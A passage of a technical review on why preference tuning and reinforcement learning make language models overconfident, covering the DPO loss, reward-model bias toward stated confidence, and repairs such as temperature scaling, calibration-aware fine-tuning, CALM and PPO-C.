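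*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured accuracy and calibration on the same MMLU questions, again counting all four options, for the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Accuracy rose in all six, from an average of 68.1% to 72.9%, whereas GPT-4's had held steady. Calibration worsened in all six, as it had in GPT-4, with average ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.22.

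They also checked whether the chat format caused the worse calibration. Tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks who is speaking, and base models don't. When the tuned models answered without the template, their ECE was still 13.1 points higher than that of the base models. The template added another 2.7 points, so most of the increase came from the training.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why base models tend to start out calibrated. The argument considers multiplying the probability of every answer above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they total 1. If the model gives the answers above the threshold too much probability overall, an s slightly below 1 lowers the training loss. If it gives them too little, an s slightly above 1 does. Once no such small change lowers the loss, the model's total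 probability for these answers must match how often they are right. This condition is weaker than a low ECE because it covers only one threshold. Reinforcement learning replaces the training loss, which enforces this condition, with a reward.

### One temperature repaired most of the damage

Anthropic researchers had seen the effect a year before OpenAI published its plots. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, these models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, and the larger ones were better calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

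The researchers then ran what they call a quick experiment on an assistant that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its token probabilities seemed very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

If a temperature of 2.5 restores calibration, then tuning acted roughly like lowering the temperature to 0.4. That would raise the top probability from 0.6 to 0.92 for the four-option model in the worked example. Kadavath and colleagues did not find this surprising, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also point to earlier Anthropic work in which RLHF models had gender bias scores very similar to those of a base model at a lower temperature.

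The repair shows that tuning had mostly distorted the scale of the assistant's scores, and that their ranking had survived well enough to be useful. If tuning had scrambled which answers the assistant was more sure of, no temperature could have made its 80% answers right 80% of the time and its 40% answers right 40% of the time.

The repair doesn't show that robustness was unaffected. As in the worked example, tuning could produce the same calibration curve whether or not it also made the model more sensitive to wording. Neither OpenAI nor Kadavath and colleagues compared the base and tuned models on reworded questions.

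Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. For example, suppose tuning left a model with 95% confidence in its answers on two topics, though it was right 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. If the remaining options also had the same probabilities on both topics, any single temperature would give the model equal confidence on both, so at least one would stay miscalibrated.

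*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) has some evidence on how much the type of training matters. The researchers took Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it on the same data with SFT, GRPO or DPO. The SFT copy had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, so its confidence was both well calibrated and good at separating right answers from wrong ones. GRPO raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence without fixing the underlying problem. SFT could therefore reverse the miscalibration from reinforcement learning in this model. However, the training data included tasks in which the model judged its own answers, which gave the SFT copy direct practice at what the test measured, and changing only the temperature provides no such practice.

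### Asking the model how sure it is

Changing the temperature requires access to a model's probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots often lack. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023) instead asked five RLHF models to state their confidence. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models gave short answers in their own words, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

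Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement between ten sampled answers per question, because token probabilities were unavailable for many of the models. People often misreport the result as stated confidence beating token probabilities. The prompts asked for confidence in several ways, including a single guess with a probability, and two or four guesses with a probability for each. The table compares the ECE of agreement with that of the four-guess prompt, where the guess with the highest probability counts as the answer.

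| Model | TriviaQA, agreement | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, agreement | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, agreement | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
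| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and in eight of them the ECE fell by more than half. Much of the gain came from asking for several guesses. Tian and colleagues took this idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. With a single guess, ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ was 0.234, hardly better than agreement, and both Claude models did worse than agreement on that dataset.

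The improvement was mostly in the scale of the confidence. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the models would be if they answered only the questions they were most confident about, averaged over different cut-offs. On SciQ, ChatGPT's score barely changed between agreement and the four-guess prompt, from 0.752 to 0.763, while Claude 1's fell from 0.786 to 0.667 and Llama's from 0.707 to 0.648. This measure depends on how many answers are right as well as how confidence ranks them, but the results give little reason to think stated confidence is generally more useful for identifying mistakes.

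Fitting a temperature improved calibration less for GPT-4's agreement than it had for the Anthropic assistant. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the ECE for agreement only from 0.445 to 0.334. This may be partly due to the sampling, because when all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is 1, and no temperature can lower that.

A change of prompt that should make no difference can also change a model's calibration. ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ was 0.234 when it gave one answer and its confidence together, but 0.340 when it gave the confidence in a second message.

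Tian and colleagues confirmed on an open model, Llama-2-70B, that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the model's probabilities. But they did not test whether tuning also worsened the calibration of its stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later tested this by asking base and tuned models for their confidence in three ways. The tuned models were worse calibrated in all 18 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.17 to 0.41.

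Unlike in the 2023 result, the stated percentages of all six tuned models were also worse calibrated than their token probabilities. But Tian and colleagues asked how likely the model's best guess was to be right, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately. The tuned models endorsed far too many of the wrong options. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, although only one could be right.

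The 2023 experiment also covered only short factual answers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on reasoning problems with known solutions, and all five overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. Stated confidence is therefore a useful substitute when probabilities are unavailable, but it needs to be checked on each task.

### The same answer, shown as the model's own

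In the experiment with four separate options, the researchers placed each option in the model's own turn, as if the model had given that answer, and then repeated the experiment with the answer in the user's message. They measured confidence as a percentage, as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability of the word "true" when the model judged the answer. The table shows how many points higher confidence was, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

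| Models and test | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On the multiple-choice questions, many of these answers labeled as the model's own were options it would not have chosen, so the label alone seems to raise confidence. On MMLU, the effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B's phrases.

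Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with users, would predict a gap in the opposite direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. Some of the gap may instead come from a slight difference in wording, since one prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

The researchers did not run the same comparison on base models, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning creates this bias. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that base models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible. They also noted that a base model has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's. A chat template supplies that information.

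The finding suggests a remedy that requires no retraining, which is to show the model its answer as if a user had written it and then ask how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked. It helps mainly by reducing overconfidence. The researchers did not report AUROC, and when they plotted confidence for right and wrong answers, the two groups largely overlapped under either framing. A user who wants to know which answers to double-check may therefore gain less than the fall in ECE suggests.

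## Open models tuned on preference pairs: how DPO produces overconfidence, and how far it can be repaired

Unlike OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4, DPO is open to inspection, and its loss alone gives a reason to expect overconfidence.

### What the DPO loss rewards

Each training example is a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, write out the loss for one example, which in the notation used above is

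loss = −log σ(u), where u = β · [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ]

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model it started from. The quantity u measures how much the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has grown since training began. It starts at 0, where the loss is 0.693.

Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer, and the model starts out giving both answers equal probability. A model that matched these people would end with 70% of the pair's combined probability on the preferred answer. But suppose every label in the data names the same winner, which *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes as the usual case. With β = 0.1, the loss then behaves like this:

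| Share of the pair's probability on the preferred answer | Loss | Push towards a larger ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.652 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.589 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.490 | 0.39 |
| 99.99% | 0.335 | 0.28 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, 1 − σ(u). At 70%, the loss still pushes the ratio up almost as strongly as at the start, because the data doesn't show that 30% of people disagreed. The loss has no minimum at any finite ratio, so the ratio keeps growing until training ends or other examples push the same weights the other way.

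Azar and colleagues pointed this out in 2023. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, they argued that RLHF's separate reward model acts as a restraint, and that without it DPO may end up always giving the same answer. Their alternative, IPO, uses a squared loss that does have a minimum, which stops the ratio from growing without limit. At β = 0.1, though, that minimum lies where the ratio is about 148 times its starting value, which in this example puts 99.3% on the preferred answer, still well past 70%.

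Recording the disagreement would help less than one might expect. If a share p of the labels favour one answer and the rest favour the other, the average DPO loss is lowest at

π(y₊|x) / π(y₋|x) = [ π₀(y₊|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ] · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, this gives exactly 70 to 30. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the ratio becomes about 4,800 to 1, and a 51% majority becomes 60%.

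RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse, where the tuned model almost entirely ignores the minority's preference. They cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects that used trained labellers, so splits like 70 to 30 are probably common. They attribute the bias to the KL penalty and replace it with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. They did not measure whether it improved calibration.

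The DPO loss also constrains only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% while the rejected one falls from 10% to 0.05%, the loss still decreases, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. *Cal-DPO* reports that preferred answers became less likely when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO, and adds a term to prevent this. (The "Cal" refers to calibrating the rewards implied by the model's probabilities, not the model's confidence.) So DPO reliably sharpens the choice within a pair, but the loss alone doesn't determine how the model's other choices change.

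### From preference pairs to multiple-choice questions

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions with right answers. A model trained to put nearly all its probability on one answer of a pair learns to do the same with the options A, B, C and D, so it is very confident even in many of its wrong answers.

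This explanation is plausible and fits the overconfidence they measured, but they did not test it directly. One could test this by training copies of one model with different values of β, or on data with different amounts of disagreement, and checking whether the copies that collapse most on preference pairs are also the most overconfident on exam questions. The argument also has a gap, because preference collapse means the model's probabilities don't match the share of people who like an answer, whereas miscalibration means they don't match how often the model is right. A tendency toward extreme probabilities could cause both, but it would at first improve calibration in a model that starts out underconfident. DPO has indeed lowered ECE in some small studies.

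The experiments cover four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, OLMo 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Xiao and colleagues describe the first three as tuned with DPO and Vicuna as tuned with RLHF. However, the only training they describe for Vicuna is fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised fine-tuning. Vicuna had the lowest ECE of the four.

The researchers pooled questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), and used 3,000 to train the repairs and 2,000 to test them. They also tested on 2,000 questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) to see whether the repairs transferred. Confidence was the probability of the chosen letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four letters added up to 1.

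They chose these models partly because their calibration was notably poor. The official Llama 3.1-8B showed "decent calibration performance" in their tests, so they used the Tulu version as a harder case. Four models chosen this way can't show how common the problem is, although the paper calls it universal. The comparison between Llama and Tulu does show that two assistants built on the same base model can differ a lot in calibration, presumably because their developers tuned them differently.

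It is also hard to tell how much of the miscalibration came from DPO. Xiao and colleagues plot the Llama model's ECE at the base, SFT and DPO stages, but their tables begin with the finished models, and they don't report accuracy for the earlier stages. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how well calibration can be repaired than of how much DPO damages it.

### Three repairs

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two repairs that train the model further. Label smoothing trains it on questions where the target probability is somewhat below 100% for the right letter, with the rest divided among the other letters. The other repair, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to predict the right letter. The table shows the resulting ECE.

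| Model and test | After alignment | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pooled questions | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna, pooled questions | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 |
| Vicuna, ARC-Challenge | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2, pooled questions | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
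| OLMo 2, ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Mistral, pooled questions | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.042 |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning had the lowest ECE in six of the eight rows and raised accuracy in all of them. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.1% on the pooled questions and from 78.1% to 80.0% on ARC-Challenge, where label smoothing lowered it to 71.2%. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the repaired models' written answers to the originals' 46% to 62% of the time, so the repair did not undo the benefits of preference tuning.

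The method's loss is −log of the probability given to the right letter, as in supervised fine-tuning. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. The method probably works because this loss, unlike a preference loss, heavily penalises confident mistakes. This loss also tends to leave base models calibrated.

The comparison with temperature scaling is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers rescored the models with 14 bins instead of 10, fine-tuning beat temperature scaling in only five of the eight comparisons. For OLMo 2 on ARC-Challenge, the ECE after temperature scaling fell from 0.116 to 0.027 in the rescoring. Changing the bins would rarely cause so large a drop on its own, so something else may have differed between the two evaluations. ARC-Challenge is also an easy test of transfer, since the models had already trained on school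 science questions from OpenBookQA.

### Is there an accuracy above which calibration is impossible?

Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger version, which trains the model to predict the question's text as well as the answer. With a calibration penalty added, this version raised the Llama model's accuracy on the pooled questions to 83.4% but left its ECE at 0.090. They explain this result with a theory of two regimes.

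The theory starts from an ideal model, the most accurate one that could have an ECE of exactly zero. Call its accuracy a*. A model with accuracy up to a* is in the calibratable regime, where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above a* is in the non-calibratable regime, where it can't. For any accuracy a, the researchers prove that some model exists with

ECE ≤ 2 · | a* − a |

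where the ECE counts all the options. If a* were 60%, a model with 65% accuracy could get its ECE down to 0.10 or less, but never to zero.

The second half of that claim is true by definition, since a* is the highest accuracy at which zero calibration error is possible. The theory is informative about real models only if a* is below 100%, but this conflicts with the assumption, in the proof of the bound, that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could always put all its probability on the right answer, which would make it perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated. Then a* would be 100%, and no model could be above it. A lower threshold requires limits on what a real network can learn, and the proof doesn't include those limits.

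A simpler objection applies when ECE counts only the chosen answer's confidence, as in the table above. Giving every chosen answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, brings ECE to zero at any level of accuracy, and the theory doesn't require confidences to be informative. The threshold therefore limits, at most, what further training can achieve.

Nobody can observe the threshold a* either, because finding it would mean searching every possible setting of the weights for the most accurate model with zero ECE. Xiao and colleagues list its value as an open question. In practice, they infer a model's regime after fine-tuning, classing it as calibratable if the fine-tuning repaired calibration without lowering accuracy. A developer therefore can't use the label to predict whether a repair will work.

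Their data do show a trade-off in this kind of training, though not a smooth one. The table gives the Llama model's results at different weights on the calibration penalty.

| Weight of the penalty | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 89.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.154 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 83.4% |
| 1.8 | 0.018 | 43.7% |
| Penalty only | 0.0002 | 24.8% |

At the recommended weight of 1, the penalty lowered accuracy by six points and did not change the ECE. Results were similar for OLMo 2 and Mistral. Only Vicuna became much better calibrated, and its accuracy fell by 23 points. The model in the last row has a near-perfect calibration score, but it is guessing.

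Training on 3,000 questions raised the Llama model's accuracy on the pooled questions by more than 20 points, but with the penalty at 1, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by less than two points. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the pooled datasets. Near-duplicate questions in the training and test sets could explain this, although the paper doesn't report any.

### How the harm depends on the measurement

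Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. At first they found no consistent trade-off. ECE fell after tuning for Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU, and for OLMo-7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage.

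They then varied two things, one of which was the score. ECE covered only the option the model favoured, whereas static calibration error computes the gaps for each option separately and averages them. Measured this way, error either rose or barely changed in each of the same three combinations of model and task.

The other was the source of the confidence. Oh and Hwang first used the total log-probability of each option's full text. Since options often share most of their wording (one MMLU question offers four masses that differ only in the exponent), they also tried using only the least likely token in each option. With that method, tuning lowered the static calibration error of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by 1% to 6% on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Finally, they listed the options in the prompt and used the probability of each option's letter. Measured this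 way with static calibration error, calibration was worse after tuning for every model on every task.

These are the "stricter" conditions under which the harm was consistent. Oh and Hwang have good reasons for preferring them, but chose them after seeing mixed results from other combinations. The conditions also suit some uses better than others. Someone who acts only on a model's top answer has little reason to care about the calibration of the other three options, and few users ask for a bare letter. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 also used letters and counted every option, so the best-known evidence of harm comes from the conditions where harm appears most reliably.

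The harm varied by model in a fairly stable way. With letters, OLMo-7B had the largest relative increase in error on every task and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this to differences in the tuning data and algorithms, since the models have similar architectures. But they compared only base models with finished ones, so they can't tell which tuning stage was responsible. The relative increase also depends on how small each base model's error was.

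### Repairs on unfamiliar data

All the repairs above need labelled questions, preferably like the ones the model will face. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs no labels. It fits the temperature so that the tuned model's confidence matches the base model's, using only questions on which the two models agree. Where they disagree, the base model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the tuned model's answer is correct, and matching it would make the tuned model underconfident.

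In August 2026, Jin, Wang and colleagues tested calibration on unfamiliar data in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. The team, which overlaps with that of Xiao and colleagues, proposed a method called CALM. It trains the model on labelled examples while also learning two adjustments for each token in the vocabulary, one multiplying the token's raw score and the other adding to it. CALM chooses these adjustments to spread out the model's probabilities on held-out prompts, which need no labels, as long as the model still does well on its training task.

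They used the same four models. For the main test, they trained or fitted each repair on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with written answers, then tested it on multiple-choice questions from the four datasets Xiao and colleagues had used. Each cell gives ECE and then accuracy.

| Method | Llama | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.178, 66.8% | 0.058, 44.7% | 0.112, 59.7% | 0.335, 59.8% |
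| Temperature scaling | 0.251, 66.8% | 0.095, 44.7% | 0.061, 59.7% | 0.274, 59.8% |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.171, 64.1% | 0.175, 42.2% | 0.181, 62.5% | 0.204, 49.3% |
| Fixed penalty on confidence | 0.143, 66.5% | 0.048, 45.7% | 0.139, 58.0% | 0.210, 44.2% |
| Alternating updates | 0.244, 39.6% | 0.327, 31.5% | 0.261, 58.9% | 0.092, 25.8% |
| CALM | 0.105, 64.5% | 0.038, 45.0% | 0.088, 59.0% | 0.082, 51.6% |

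Temperature scaling made calibration worse in two of the four models because of the temperatures that were fitted. The best temperature for the Llama model on multiple-choice questions was 2.18, which lowers its confidence. On Alpaca it was 0.53, which raised the confidence of a model that was already overconfident on the test questions. Anthropic's early assistant had needed about the same temperature on three tests, but those tests were more similar to one another than Alpaca is to multiple-choice questions.

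CALM improved the calibration of all four models, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8.2 points and Llama's by 2.4. Llama also lost 5.8 points on average across five general benchmarks. Two simplified versions of CALM, the fixed penalty and the alternating updates, lowered Mistral's accuracy even more. The alternating updates gave Mistral a low ECE largely by reducing it to guessing.

CALM's lead is also less certain than it looks in the table. Over three training runs, its ECE averaged 0.110 for Llama and 0.149 for Mistral, with standard deviations of 0.085 and 0.121, though its results for Vicuna and OLMo 2 barely varied. Jin and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of settings for CALM on each model, but only one setting for calibration-aware fine-tuning in the multiple-choice tests. The ECEs they list for choosing CALM's settings are identical to their reported results, which suggests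 that they chose the settings using the test questions.

In an experiment on Mistral, accuracy fell when each token had its own adjustments. A single pair of adjustments shared by all tokens left accuracy at 59.9% but lowered ECE only to 0.314. Separate adjustments for each token lowered ECE to 0.082, but accuracy dropped to 51.6%. Unlike a temperature, separate adjustments can change which option ranks first, so they may also make a model more or less robust to rewording. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues tested their repaired models on reworded questions.

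When the training and test questions came from the same multiple-choice datasets, temperature scaling worked best for three of the four models, with ECEs from 0.022 to 0.059 across all four. Calibration-aware fine-tuning left every model with an ECE near 0.24, while Xiao and colleagues had reported 0.024 to 0.065 for the same four models on similar questions. The two papers therefore rank these repairs in opposite orders, possibly because Jin and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high and a different version of the loss. Their fine-tuned models gained more accuracy, by 5 to 12 points, and may have become overconfident by fitting the training questions too closely. Calibration-aware fine-tuning looked like the best repair in 2025, but its results evidently depend a good deal on how aggressively the model is trained.

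Jin and colleagues also tested short written answers, training on one set of factual questions (PopQA) and testing on another (TriviaQA). They measured confidence by agreement among 20 sampled answers. The average ECE was 0.085 without repair and 0.067 with CALM. The fixed penalty raised it to 0.102 and calibration-aware fine-tuning to 0.111, even with the best of three settings for each model. Label smoothing raised it to 0.646, and to 1.0 for Vicuna, which means the model gave the same answer every time and was always wrong. With 300 questions, CALM's small advantage could be partly due to chance, but the other three repairs clearly left the models worse calibrated than no repair did.

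## Rewards that favour confident answers: reward models and right-or-wrong scoring

Preference collapse can push a model's token probabilities to extremes. The rewards used in RLHF and RLVR can also encourage overconfidence more directly. A learned reward model may score an answer higher just because it states high confidence. An automatic correctness check scores only whether the answer is right, so overstating confidence doesn't lower the reward.

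### Reward models favour high stated confidence

Tian and colleagues measured stated confidence only after RLHF. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared it before and after preference tuning. They asked two pairs of open models to answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. One pair was a Llama 3 8B model before and after RLHF, and the other was Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. In both pairs, the ratings were fairly spread out before preference tuning and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

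To test whether the reward could be responsible, the researchers took about 3,000 prompts from RewardBench, a test set for reward models that pairs a good answer to each prompt with a poor one. They added an instruction to each prompt to state a confidence from 0 to 10, and appended a random confidence score to each answer, 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. The table shows how often each model scored the first option above the second. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are ordinary reward models. Tulu 2 is the DPO-tuned model from the first experiment, whose probabilities imply a reward.

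| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer over poor answer, no confidence shown | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Same good answer, high confidence over low | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Same poor answer, high confidence over low | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Poor answer with high confidence over good answer with low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

The two reward models favoured high confidence almost as strongly in poor answers as in good ones, where favouring it is reasonable. The appended confidence number often outweighed the quality of the answer. ArmoRM scored the poor answer higher in 8% of pairs when no confidence was shown, but in 59% when the poor answer had the high confidence number.

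Tulu 2's stated confidence also rose after DPO, which uses no separate reward model, so a biased reward model can't be the whole explanation. The preference data may favour confident answers.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues modified PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for RLHF, in two ways. Their first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with high and low confidence attached. With R for the reward model's score, the loss is

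loss = −log σ( R(good, high) − R(good, low) ) − log σ( R(poor, low) − R(poor, high) )

This training raises the score for high confidence in good answers and for low confidence in poor ones. Afterwards, the Llama 3 reward model favoured high confidence in 38% of the poor answers, down from 94%. When no confidence was shown, it still picked the good answer about as often as before.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

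r = r₀ + 2 · (r₀ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the score of the answer with its stated confidence removed, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

Neither method requires labels showing which answers are correct, so both can use ordinary preference data. But neither rewards the model for stating its true chance of being right. In PPO-C, the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 100% when the answer's expected score is above average and 0% when it is below.

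The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from SFT versions, and tested them on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. The table averages the 24 combinations of model, dataset and answer format. "PPO with confidence prompts" uses the ordinary reward model, but some of its training prompts ask the model for its confidence.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
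| SFT only | 0.378 | 0.560 | 56.7% |
| PPO | 0.362 | 0.555 | 59.4% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.388 | 0.533 | 59.2% |
| PPO-M | 0.307 | 0.562 | 59.9% |
| PPO-C | 0.298 | 0.563 | 59.7% |

Plain PPO raised ECE in only 11 of the 24 combinations, and average ECE fell slightly as accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration. PPO with confidence prompts tests their explanation better, because its reward model scored stated confidences during training. It left ECE higher than after SFT in 15 combinations. In three of the 12 Llama combinations, AUROC was exactly 0.5, as it would be if the model stated the same confidence every time.

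PPO-M lowered ECE relative to plain PPO in 23 of the 24 combinations, and PPO-C did so in all 24, with little change in average accuracy. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, PPO-C lowered Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046. But average AUROC hardly changed, so the models mostly learned to state lower confidence, without getting much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

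A version for DPO, which adds the two comparisons from PPO-M to the DPO loss, did improve that ability. In a Mistral model already tuned with DPO, average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224, AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633, and accuracy rose by one point.

Leng and colleagues did not measure robustness to rewording in their main experiments. They used two answer formats but did not report how often the answer to the same question changed from right to wrong between formats.

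### What a right-or-wrong reward pays for

RLVR has no reward model to be biased, but its usual reward still gives a model no reason to report doubt. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and the model states confidence q. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

expected reward = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so the model gets the same reward for an answer whether it reports 10% or 100%. Saying "I don't know" gets 0, which is less than the expected reward for a guess with even a 5% chance of being right.

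Token probabilities fare worse, because the reward pushes them towards overconfidence even if the model starts out calibrated. If the model samples option i with probability πᵢ and that option is right with probability pᵢ, the expected reward is Σ πᵢ pᵢ. The calibrated four-option model from the worked example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, gets an average reward of 0.42. It would get 0.60 by putting all its probability on the first option, although that option is right only 60% of the time.

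### Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on the same decisions

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared SFT with RLVR on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on either 500 CommonsenseQA questions or 500 OpenAI Moderation messages, which the model had to label safe or unsafe. They also tested the models on datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA for multiple-choice questions and XSTest for safety labels. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the final decision.

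The table averages the three model sizes. Each cell gives ECE and then accuracy.

| Test | Starting model | SFT | RLVR | RLVR with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.226, 75.0% | 0.074, 76.3% | 0.187, 79.8% | 0.131, 78.4% |
| OpenBookQA (new data) | 0.123, 86.3% | 0.046, 86.9% | 0.077, 91.1% | 0.030, 92.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.193, 79.4% | 0.042, 86.5% | 0.113, 88.5% | 0.076, 88.9% |
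| XSTest (new data) | 0.189, 79.8% | 0.090, 83.0% | 0.153, 84.6% | 0.103, 85.4% |

RLVR gave higher accuracy than SFT but much worse calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues call the two methods' effects opposite, which is a little strong, since RLVR also lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test. They attribute most of that fall to higher accuracy, and the results support this. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the RLVR models came close to this on XSTest, with an error rate of 15.4% and an ECE of 0.153.

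However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the SFT models gave their decisions immediately while the RLVR models reasoned first. Two experiments by the same researchers suggest that the reasoning matters a great deal.

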